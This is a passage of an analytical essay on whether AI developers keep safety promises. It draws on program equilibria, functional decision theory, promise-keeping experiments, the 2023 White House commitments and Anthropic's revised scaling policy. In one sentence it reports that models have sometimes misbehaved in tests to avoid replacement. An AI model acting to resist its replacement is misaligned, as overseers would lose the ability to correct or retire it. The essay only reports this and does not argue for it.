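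Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for a single encounter. Programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff (Step 1). The players don't need to be patient, as they would in a repeated game, because the other program punishes a deviation in the same round.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If one program contains an extra blank space, the two are no longer identical and both defect. Later researchers designed programs that respond to the other program's behavior instead of its exact code.

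*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the logic of provability. One program of this type, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem to face a circle, since each must prove something about a program that is waiting for a proof about it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate. Each would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true.
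2. The proof system can itself establish step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can establish "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement.
4. Both programs therefore find a proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FairBot with such a limit that still cooperates with itself once the limit is large enough.

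Another program simulates its opponent instead of searching for a proof. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. If the opponent is the same kind of program, it may run a simulation too, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of them cooperates without simulating. A program that always defects gets only 0.1 on average against it in the running example. The simple method fails with three players, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Each simulated program has a 95% chance of simulating its two opponents, so it starts 1.9 more simulations on average, and their number keeps growing. A joint pause among several developers would need a more careful design than a pause between two.

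Full access to the other side's code is unusual, so Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

None of these results depends on FDT. A causal decision theorist would also submit a cooperative program, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. But the results do require each player to know that the program it has read is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues note that company bylaws can serve as programs. A rival can read an AI developer's bylaws, but the developer's leaders may reinterpret or amend them after the rival has paused. Like those leaders, the hitchhiker can still change his mind, in his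 case once he is in the city. Explaining why he should pay requires FDT or something like it.

### Bomb and blackmail

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) attacks the theory at this point with the case of an agent facing two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is safe but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that the agent would take Right. Under FDT, the agent should take Left and burn, because an agent whose procedure outputs "Left" would almost certainly have found Left empty and saved $100.

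MacAskill considers this absurd. He defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the result of every option should choose the one with the best result. This principle rules out burning to death because of a prediction, but it also rules out paying once the hitchhiker is in the city, since he is certain that he will be $1,000 richer if he refuses. Anyone who wants to use FDT's reason for keeping promises therefore has to give up Guaranteed Payoffs and needs a response to the bomb case.

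Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, replies that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that defined the problem before the agent saw the boxes. By that standard, a policy of taking Left almost certainly saves $100, with a negligible risk of death. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares argues similarly that the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad situations impossible, or at least very unlikely. For example, blackmailers rarely target an agent that would refuse to pay.

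The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who will never be in such a position again. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

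Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for FDT is that its followers end up richer in Newcomb-style problems, where someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. Schwarz answers that who does better depends on the comparison. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, but people who would refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face blackmail less often. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

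Schwarz also thinks an agent can get the benefits of functional decision theory without adopting it. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a twin who cares about the other twin will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Both use ordinary causal reasoning to do what they most want. Similarly, MacIntosh reads Gauthier's promise-keeper as valuing keeping its word for its own sake. MacAskill instead suggests, much like Parfit, that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have.

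### Does the theory give definite answers?

To apply FDT, an agent has to work out what else would be different if its procedure gave a different output. But the output of a fixed procedure on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 had a different sum. Schwarz observes that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement like that. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for working out what would be different, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presents the theory in a peer-reviewed journal, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

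It is also unclear when two systems are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If people there use the sign for positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the calculator is doing ordinary arithmetic. Otherwise, it is computing something else. MacAskill thinks only an interpretation of the symbols can settle the question, so no fact about the machines determines what a follower of FDT should do.

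In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the theory has no definite implication unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. A driver who studies a hitchhiker's face does not run such a copy. If the hitchhiker will in fact pay, a world where the same decision procedure refuses is logically impossible, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about what the driver would have concluded in that world.

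A pragmatic version of FDT avoids this metaphysical question. The agent starts with the act that causal reasoning favours. It then looks for links between its own decision and other people's, using ordinary evidence such as tests of whether a predictor's forecasts vary with the agent's choices. It weights each link by the probability that it is real, and chooses a different act only if it expects to do better.

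To put numbers on this version, suppose the rival has already paused. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that the rival paused because it correctly modelled the developer's decision, rather than for unrelated reasons. Keeping the promise is worth 1 in both cases. Breaking it is worth 1 + *g* if the rival paused for unrelated reasons, and 0 if the rival modelled the decision correctly, because it would have foreseen the breach. Keeping the promise is therefore better when *p* > *g*/(1 + *g*). This means *p* must exceed 50% when the temptation *g* is 1, and 90% when it is 9. These thresholds are the same as the minimum discount factors in Step 1, but they apply to the developer's belief that the rival modelled its decision instead of to its patience.

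*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) makes a different concession to the critics. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind himself to pay if he can do so before he meets the driver. Schmied proposes that people make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They can then still call the payment irrational, but pay anyway out of loyalty to their past selves. This gives almost the same practical advice as FDT, but doesn't claim that it is rational to burn to death in an otherwise empty universe.

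Schmied does not think this framing is ultimately correct. Wei Dai, whose earlier work influenced FDT, objects in the comments that it gives up the more important argument, which is about what "rational" means. Another commenter jokingly asks whether he has just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he has to split $10 with someone. This is a real difficulty, because whether a commitment would have been good depends on what others have committed to, and two people who both insist on $9 will get nothing.

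On Schmied's version, someone judging a developer's promise faces a question about psychology rather than a dispute about rationality. Schmied thinks people can mentally bind themselves to act, much as someone may resolve to get up early and then do so, but says that how far this works when the stakes are high is an empirical question.

### How do others predict a developer?

FDT gives a developer a reason to keep its promise only if someone's trust depended on how it would decide. MacAskill points out that people can often predict a choice without modelling the chooser's reasoning, for example from the person's past behaviour. On the most natural reading of FDT, such a prediction is merely correlated with the choice, so FDT recommends the same action as causal decision theory.

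Suppose a rival trusts a developer because it kept its last four pledges. Breaking the fifth would not change those four or the trust the developer received this year. A defender of FDT could answer that the same procedure produced all five decisions. But FDT evaluates the procedure's output on the present input, and the earlier pledges may have involved much smaller temptations. Schwarz asks whether one may hold the procedure's outputs on other problems fixed while imagining a different output on this one, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say. A good record therefore strongly links the present decision to the trust already received only when the new case closely resembles the old ones, which a final dealing or one with an unprecedented prize does not.

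Forecasts based on incentives provide even less of a link. Someone who considers only what a company would gain or lose by a breach expects the same of any company in the same position, however its leaders think. When the incentives favour a breach, that forecaster expects one from all of them, and a developer gains nothing by being an exception if nobody can see that it is one.

One way for rivals to model a developer's reasoning is to ask what they would do in its place. Executives with similar training and pressures may somewhat resemble the psychological twins. But a rival whose own leaders would break the promise will predict a breach, even if the developer would have kept it. Leaders may also differ on the most important questions, such as whether the world would be safer if their own company won.

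Governments mostly see public statements and formal rules. They can also impose conditions, as two attorneys general did with OpenAI's Charter (Step 3), so they don't have to predict what a company's leaders would choose. Outside reviewers who studied how a company makes decisions, as Step 5 suggested, would be more like Parfit's driver.

Senior employees are the closest to that position now. In meetings, they can hear how leaders weigh a safety promise against a launch date, and they may notice if the leaders privately treat the promise as disposable. Unlike a recruit who has read only the company's published policy, an engineer who stays because of what she has seen in those meetings is relying on a model of how the leaders decide.

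Whether keeping the promise is the better policy depends on the mix of these groups. Suppose some people trust a developer 80% of the time because of its record, whatever it intends, and the rest can read its intentions perfectly. In the running example, keeping the promise is better only if the second group provides more than 44% of the trust at stake. If the temptation is 9, that group has to provide more than 88%. A developer that depends mainly on customers and officials who judge it by its record is unlikely to reach either figure.

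Even a perfect forecast gives leaders who reason causally no further reason to keep a promise, because by the time they must keep it, they have already received the benefits of being trusted. An outsider would therefore need to know how the leaders think about a promise that has become a burden. If they ask only what they can still lose by breaking it, they are reasoning like the hitchhiker who refuses to pay. If they also ask whether anyone who foresaw this choice would have relied on them, FDT may describe them fairly well, even if they have never heard of it.

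## Step 7: Test whether a disposition adds anything to reputation

Leaders who keep promises only to protect future dealings will usually act the same way as leaders who value keeping their word. A disposition adds something to reputation only if the two kinds of leader would sometimes act differently in cases that matter to someone relying on a developer's promise.

### Five cases

The table below uses the running example, in which a breach gains 1 and later dealings are worth 9. On the reputational account, a developer does what benefits it and has no reason to do otherwise, so one column gives both the prediction and the advice. Disposition has two columns because the prediction and the advice can differ. A developer disposed to keep its word will tend to keep it, but under Gauthier's theory and FDT, it should do so only if someone's cooperation depended on what the developer would do.

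| Case | Reputation: prediction and advice | Disposition: prediction | Disposition: advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would see the breach, and dealings continue | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The breach would probably stay hidden | Break if the chance of exposure is below 1/9 | Keep | Keep if partners could tell in advance what the developer would do |
| No later dealings remain | Break | Keep | Keep if partners could tell in advance |
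| The breach might put the developer beyond punishment | Break if the prize is large enough (above 89 if the chance of escape is 10%) | Keep, unless the prize is too tempting | Keep only if partners almost never mistake a promise-breaker for a promise-keeper |
| The other party cannot retaliate | Break, unless somebody else would punish the breach | Keep, if the disposition extends to such parties | Keep only if someone cooperated because they foresaw this |

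The two disposition columns can differ from each other as well as from the reputation column. Gauthier's argument gives a developer no reason to keep its promises to people who have nothing to offer it and whose treatment nobody else cares about (Step 5), but a developer that values keeping its word for its own sake would keep those promises too. So an outsider who hears that a company always keeps its promises should ask which people it has kept them to.

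### A promise about retired models

A company that trains AI models could make a promise to its models, but a retired model is only a file and cannot complain or withhold its work. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) comes close to such a promise. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model it retires and record the model's preferences, but it does not commit to acting on them.

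Anthropic made this promise publicly, in a text that is not addressed to the models. It gave four reasons and called the models' own welfare the most speculative. The others are that some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models have sometimes misbehaved in tests to avoid replacement. Users and researchers can complain if the company deletes a model. Newer models might also behave worse if they learned that it had broken its word to older ones. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic gives both "precautionary and prudential reasons" for wanting high-trust relationships with its models.

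Some outsiders already react to how the company treats old models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitments "excellent first steps" that went beyond anything at other AI labs. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects strongly to how labs retire models and argues that it harms the alignment of future ones. In the essay's data, newer Claude models mind retirement less than older ones did, and Fiora Starlight suspects they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. This is speculative, but if future models do respond to how past ones were treated, they can punish the company for breaking its promise.

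The promise is also, in Anthropic's words, "small and low-cost". Suppose that deleting the old weights would save the company the equivalent of 0.01 years' worth of trust, and that only a twentieth of its trust comes from people who would mind. That twentieth is worth 0.45 years' worth of trust over all later years, so the promise is worth keeping if a deletion would have at least about a 2% chance of being exposed. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's storage, but a few employees probably could, so reputation alone can explain why Anthropic would keep this promise.

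Anthropic promises less when a promise would cost more to keep. Serving old models to the public costs roughly in proportion to the number of models served. After the company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers and gave it a place to publish essays, but it did not commit to doing the same for other models. In *Model deprecations*, which covers retirements up to November 2026, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models public again. Kenyan rose exporters also promised about as much as they could afford to deliver (Step 1). But an honest company would also avoid promising what it might be unable to pay for, so this pattern doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive. An expensive promise to a party with no defenders would be a better test.

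### Why a disposition might be redundant

Most of a developer's promises are part of ordinary business. It promises a level of service to customers, computing power to recruits, and a report by a set date to regulators. The other party soon finds out whether the developer has kept its word, and usually expects to deal with it again. An outsider can predict what the developer will do by knowing how much it would gain from breaking the promise, how much later dealings are worth to it, and how likely it is to be found out. Assuming that the developer is also honest doesn't change the prediction, and adds a trait that nobody has measured.

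A defender of the reputational account can also explain many apparent exceptions. A company that kept a promise in secret may have feared a leak. A chief executive who refused to cheat in a final deal may have wanted the respect of colleagues, or another job. These explanations are often plausible, because companies and their leaders rarely face a dealing that is truly secret or final. But if the defender can always suggest another possible audience, the reputational account would fit any observation and so predict nothing.

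A different defence treats the disposition as a preference (Step 5) and counts it as one more payoff. Let *k* be the value that a developer's leaders place on keeping their word. The condition from Step 2 becomes

*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g* − *k*.

If *k* is 0.5, the temptation in the running example falls from 1 to 0.5, and the required chance of exposure falls from 0.11 to 0.06. If *k* is 1 or more, the promise holds even if nobody could find out about a breach. This version keeps the mathematics of Step 1 and needs no new theory of rationality. But it implies that something other than reputation can make a promise hold, since *k* does not depend on anyone discovering a breach.

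### What reputation models assume

Some reputation models work only because players may have dispositions. In Kreps and colleagues' model, players can cooperate despite knowing which round is last, because one of them might be committed to a fixed rule (Step 3). Without that possibility, a self-interested player would have no committed player to imitate.

"Reputation" means different things in different models. In Vanderschraaf's imagined community, it is a public label that records whether a member has cheated, and others can act on it without judging the member's character. In Kreps and colleagues' model, it is a belief about what kind of player someone is. A label is enough to sustain promises as long as further dealings are always possible. When partners know their dealings are about to end, they need the belief, because they know the label will soon be useless.

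A defender of redundancy can reply that cooperation could last even if every developer were self-interested, as long as partners thought that one of them might not be. But that false belief would be hard to maintain. Suppose partners have seen ten developers reach their last dealing and one kept its word, so they put the chance of a promise-keeper at 10%. By Step 3's rough estimate, they will cooperate until about 29 rounds from the end. If 20 more developers reach their last dealing and all cheat, the record becomes one in 30, and cooperation stops about 89 rounds from the end. The belief lasts only if some developers do keep their promises at the end, or if partners haven't yet seen enough last dealings to learn otherwise.

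AI developers have had very few last dealings with one another, so an unfounded belief could survive among them for some time. The models also don't establish whether being committed is wise, since a player who always follows tit for tat may be making a mistake that others benefit from imitating. The models therefore give an outsider a reason to care whether dispositions exist, but give a developer no reason to acquire one.

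### Promises between strangers

Experimenters can remove most of the reputational incentive by letting strangers deal with each other once and anonymously. Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) did this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first player could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could either keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the first player $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second player had kept the money or the die roll had been unlucky.

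Rolling cost the second player $4 and could bring no later reward from the first player. Even so, 44% of second players rolled when neither side could send a message, and 67% rolled when they could send the first player a note beforehand. Charness and Dufwenberg repeated the comparison with a payment of $7 to each player if they made no deal, and the notes again raised the share of second players who rolled.

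In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people care about keeping their word itself or about not disappointing someone who expects them to keep it. He ran the experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany.

1. Two students exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance.
2. The computer picked one of them to make the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's second player, with euros instead of dollars.
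3. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. Only the student making the choice knew about the switch.
4. That student could read the new partner's earlier messages, and so learn whether somebody else had promised the new partner a roll.

Among students who had made a promise, 73% rolled for the person they had promised, and 54% rolled for a new partner to whom someone else had made a promise. These new partners did not know about the switch, so they expected a roll just as much as the old ones did. If students cared only about not disappointing others, they should have rolled equally often for both.

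| Condition | Share who chose to roll |
|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg: $5 for not dealing, no messages | 44% (20 of 45) |
| The same, with messages from the second player | 67% (28 of 42) |
| $7 for not dealing, no messages | 25% (12 of 48) |
| The same, with messages from the second player | 49% (24 of 49) |
| Vanberg: had promised this partner | 73% (227 of 309) |
| Had promised someone else, and the new partner had another student's promise | 54% (129 of 238) |
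| Had promised nothing and kept the same partner | 52% (39 of 75) |

No two students met more than once in Vanberg's experiment, and the person who received the money never learned what the other had chosen. If reputation were the only motive, nobody would have rolled. More than half of the students who had promised their partner nothing still rolled, which suggests generosity or a sense of fairness. The share was about 19 percentage points higher among students who had made the promise themselves. But 27% of students broke their own promise to their partner to gain €4. Students also rolled less often as they played more rounds, by about 2 percentage points a round in one of Vanberg's statistical models. This decline fits Binmore's view that unselfish cooperation fades with experience.

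Charness and Dufwenberg had explained their own results by guilt. Let τ be the second player's estimate of how confident the first player is of a roll, and let γ measure how much the second player minds letting someone down. If the second player doesn't roll, the first gets nothing after expecting 10τ dollars. Rolling is then the better choice when

10 > 14 − 10γτ, or equivalently γτ > 0.4.

Someone with a γ of 0.5 will roll only if τ is above 0.8. A promise can therefore work by raising the first player's confidence, which makes the second player feel guiltier about breaking it. As this account predicts, players who rolled gave higher estimates of the first players' confidence than players who did not, in all five versions of the experiment. But Vanberg points out that players who intend to roll may assume that others expect them to, so the choice could cause the belief instead of the other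 way around.

Vanberg's result may also depend on both students having made promises. Experimenters in Rome later added his partner switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where only one side sends a message. Promisers rolled 74% of the time for their original partner and 70% for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rolled only 59% of the time for a new partner who had received no promise. *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people are most inclined to keep a promise when the other side has promised something in return. If the same is true of companies, developers would be more disposed to keep a joint commitment to pause than a commitment one of them announced to the public.

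The form of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), when players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, they behaved much as they did when they could send no message. A pledge that several companies sign without changing a word may similarly create a weaker sense of obligation than one that a company's leaders wrote and argued for themselves.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether promising changes behaviour. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* found that people who made promises were more trustworthy even when nobody received their messages. But when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises, average cooperation did not fall. Trustworthy people may just be more willing to make promises. In that case a promise is some evidence of character, although it doesn't make anyone more reliable. That evidence would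 weaken if unreliable people learned to make the same promises.

An anonymous player might also want to look good to the experimenter, who pays out the money. Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013), in *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation*, tested this by comparing ordinary payment with a procedure that hid each player's choices from the experimenter too. They found no evidence that messages increased cooperation under either procedure, so their experiment couldn't show whether the effect of promises depends on the experimenter seeing the choices. It does show that the effect is less dependable than the figures from Santa Barbara and Jena suggest.

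The experiments make it likely that some people keep some promises for reasons other than reputation. They are weak evidence about an AI developer, whose leaders decide as a group, answer to shareholders and may stand to gain billions of dollars by breaking a commitment. Binmore would say that the students brought habits from everyday life, where reputation does matter. Reputation could then explain how the disposition arose, but a student who acts on that habit in an anonymous game is still keeping a promise without a reputational reason to do so.

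### The cost of judging each promise separately

Hobbes warned the Foole against counting on other people's errors. A developer that breaks promises whenever it expects to gain also has to worry about its own errors. Suppose a developer makes 20 promises, and the true chance of exposure is 0.3 for each. A breach gains 1 but loses 9 if exposed, for an average net loss of 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7, so the developer should keep every promise. But it can only estimate the chance of exposure. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it breaks a promise whenever the estimate is below 0.11.

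An estimate that low is 1.9 standard deviations below the truth, which happens about 2.9% of the time. With 20 independent estimates, the chance that at least one is that low is

1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁰ ≈ 44%.

The developer therefore has almost an even chance of finding at least one breach that looks profitable, and each such breach loses 1.7 on average. A rule of always keeping its promises would avoid these losses without requiring any estimates.

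Leaders who want to break a promise may also underestimate the risk. If their estimates average 0.2 instead of 0.3, the chance of at least one mistaken breach rises to about 98%.

A rule also has a disadvantage, because it forbids breaches that really would benefit the developer. Suppose nobody could discover a breach of one of the 20 promises. The developer that judges each promise separately would probably notice this and gain 0.86 on average, but it would lose about 0.93 through mistakes on the other 19, so the rule is still slightly better. If this were true of two promises, judging each one separately would be better.

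The developer could instead correct its estimates. If it knows from experience that the chance of exposure is nearly always between 0.2 and 0.4, it should treat an estimate of 0.1 as probably a mistake. Combining the two sources of evidence in the usual statistical way gives a figure of about 0.26, and the developer keeps its promise. It ends up acting almost as if it had the rule. But this requires leaders to distrust their own estimate just when it implies that they can get away with breaking a promise.

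This argument for a rule depends entirely on reputation, since the only loss it includes is that of later dealings. It supports something that looks like a disposition without assuming that honesty is valuable in itself. To work, the rule has to hold even when leaders feel sure that a breach is safe, because they will feel equally sure when they are wrong. The argument gives leaders little reason to keep a promise in a dealing they have correctly identified as the last, because no later trust is at stake.

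### Redundant in which sense?

A disposition probably helps explain why people keep promises, beyond what reputation explains. Students in Jena treated their own promises differently from other people's, although reputation gave them no reason to. For AI developers, the answer depends on whether they have kept promises when doing so was against their interests and no one was watching (Step 8).

A disposition also adds to the justification for keeping commitments. Reputation can support a general rule of keeping promises when leaders are bad at judging whether a breach would be exposed. But when they know that a breach would do them no harm, the reason to keep a promise has to come from Gauthier's argument, FDT or the value of honesty itself.

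Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise can put a number on what the disposition adds. Let *r* be the chance that the developer's incentives are enough to make it keep the promise. Let *d* be the chance that its disposition would make it do so if the incentives were not enough. The chance that it keeps the promise is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

If *r* is 0.95, even a perfect disposition adds only 5 percentage points to the chance that the developer keeps its commitment, so an outsider can reasonably ignore it. If *r* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, the disposition triples that chance, from 20% to 60%.

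Whether that changes the decision depends on what the outsider stands to lose. In the running example, a rival should rely on a promise that the developer is more likely than not to keep (Step 5). If *r* is 0.6, the developer's character makes no difference to the decision. If *r* is 0.2, *d* has to be above 0.375. If the rival would lose 8 by pausing alone, it needs a chance of about 89% that the developer will keep its promise. Then *d* has to be above 0.72 even if *r* is 0.6, so the rival would need good evidence of the developer's character as well as its incentives.

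## Step 8: Read the developers' record

AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, and some of them have since become burdensome to keep. A judge can therefore compare what the companies did with what reputation and disposition would each predict.

### What each account predicts

If developers keep promises only to protect their reputations, we would expect them to do best on promises that are easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. We would also expect them to weaken a demanding promise as the time to keep it approaches, and to make large sacrifices only when a group they depend on will notice and reward them. We would expect a developer disposed to keep its word to keep even demanding promises that nobody can check, and to promise less because it expects to be bound.

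Either reputation or disposition could explain most kept promises. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a company has the disposition to keep its commitments, and the company then keeps a popular promise. If a company with the disposition would keep that promise 90% of the time and a company without it 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the judge's estimate only to 43%. If a company without the disposition would keep the promise just 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 86%.

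Evidence of the stronger kind is hard to find because outsiders rarely hear about it when a company keeps an expensive promise that nobody could have checked. A judge can therefore lose confidence in a company's disposition more easily than gain it.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the results.

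Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points for that commitment.

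A low score doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its defences against thieves. Suppose 70% of companies protect their weights well, and a quarter of those publish enough to earn a point. A company with no points would still have a 64% chance of protecting its weights well. Silence is much stronger evidence of a breach when the promise was to publish. If 70% of companies kept that promise, and researchers could find evidence in 90% of those cases, a company with no points would have only a 19% chance of having kept it.

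Some of the promises also hardly applied to the companies that made them. The commitments covered only new models more powerful than the best existing ones, and Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely do not develop models. Apple signed only five months before the search ended.

The scores fit both reputation and disposition as reasons for keeping commitments. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members probably have the most public trust to lose, and companies scored worst on a promise that outsiders find very hard to check. Reputation could explain both results. But the scoring method counts only public evidence, so it could have produced the same pattern even if every company had kept every promise. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without promising anything. A judge can still use them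 to see which companies give outsiders evidence that they have kept their word.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test, because it included a promise that could have become very expensive. The first version, from September 2023, described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. Later versions gave the company more ways to avoid doing so.

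| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its safeguards fell behind its models | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant rivals had strong safeguards and it had not yet matched them | In other cases |

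Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 exception already made all the commitments conditional in principle. Under that version, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the 2026 version, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

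In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic says when it will delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply.

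Gauthier's constrained maximizer would also promise to hold back only if it expected others to do the same. But the appendix requires no delay in a close race with even one careless rival. With four rivals, each 80% likely to have strong safeguards, there is only a 41% chance that all four do (Step 5), and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one. Anthropic does promise to delay when it is clearly ahead, but that is when it sacrifices the least by delaying, and the promise stops applying as a rival catches up.

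### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic said it was withdrawing the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it had expected clearer evidence and faster government action. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. According to a RAND report it cited, some of the security that later stages might require was "currently not possible".

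Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new version, defended it by arguing that nobody knew enough in advance to specify when a unilateral pause would be wise. He also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause. He preferred ambitious goals that staff believed they could achieve, and said the old policy had worked best when it set goals of that kind, such as making models harder to misuse for biological weapons.

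Karnofsky also denied that AI developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies prefer an open race to joint restraint, they don't fear losing the benefits of cooperation, so the punishments in Step 1 cannot deter them. Outsiders have little way to check his claim about these companies because he chose not to name them.

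The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to be open about the change but still considered it a broken promise. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a good reason for abandoning a promise does not remove the consequences of having made it. He thought the change would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements.

Much of the dispute was about how firm the promise had seemed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, who had dismissed a sceptic by insisting that the policy's conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would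 never change. Habryka and Mowshowitz believed that Anthropic had benefited from people thinking the promise was firm. Habryka added that this impression had given employees "social license" to work there.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. Such accounts would help show how much harm the change did. In the terms used here, the change was a withdrawal, because Anthropic announced it before the conditions for a pause had clearly been met. But an engineer who had joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment could not get back the years spent there.

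Habryka himself called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and did not think Anthropic should pause just because it had once promised to, but he wanted the company held accountable for the promise. This is close to Parfit's view that it can be useful to be trustworthy even when keeping a particular promise would be foolish. Gauthier's later test might also release Anthropic, if keeping the promise would leave it worse off than if it had never made one (Step 5).

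Under functional decision theory, it matters whether anyone's trust depended on correctly foreseeing what Anthropic would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the theory, wrote that he had never believed in the policy and so did not feel betrayed. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. The promise had earned Anthropic little trust from people who foresaw its withdrawal, and those who relied on it had misjudged the company. If most of the trust came from people who misjudged Anthropic, the theory gave it little reason to keep its word.

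The reputational account easily explains the withdrawal, since competition had made the promise harder to keep and Anthropic could withdraw it openly. The withdrawal is evidence against an unconditional disposition to keep promises, but not against a disposition to hold back when others do. Suppose a company with a strong disposition to keep promises would have withdrawn this one 40% of the time, and a company without it 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 40% chance that Anthropic had this disposition should then lower that estimate to 23%.

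### What the withdrawal cost

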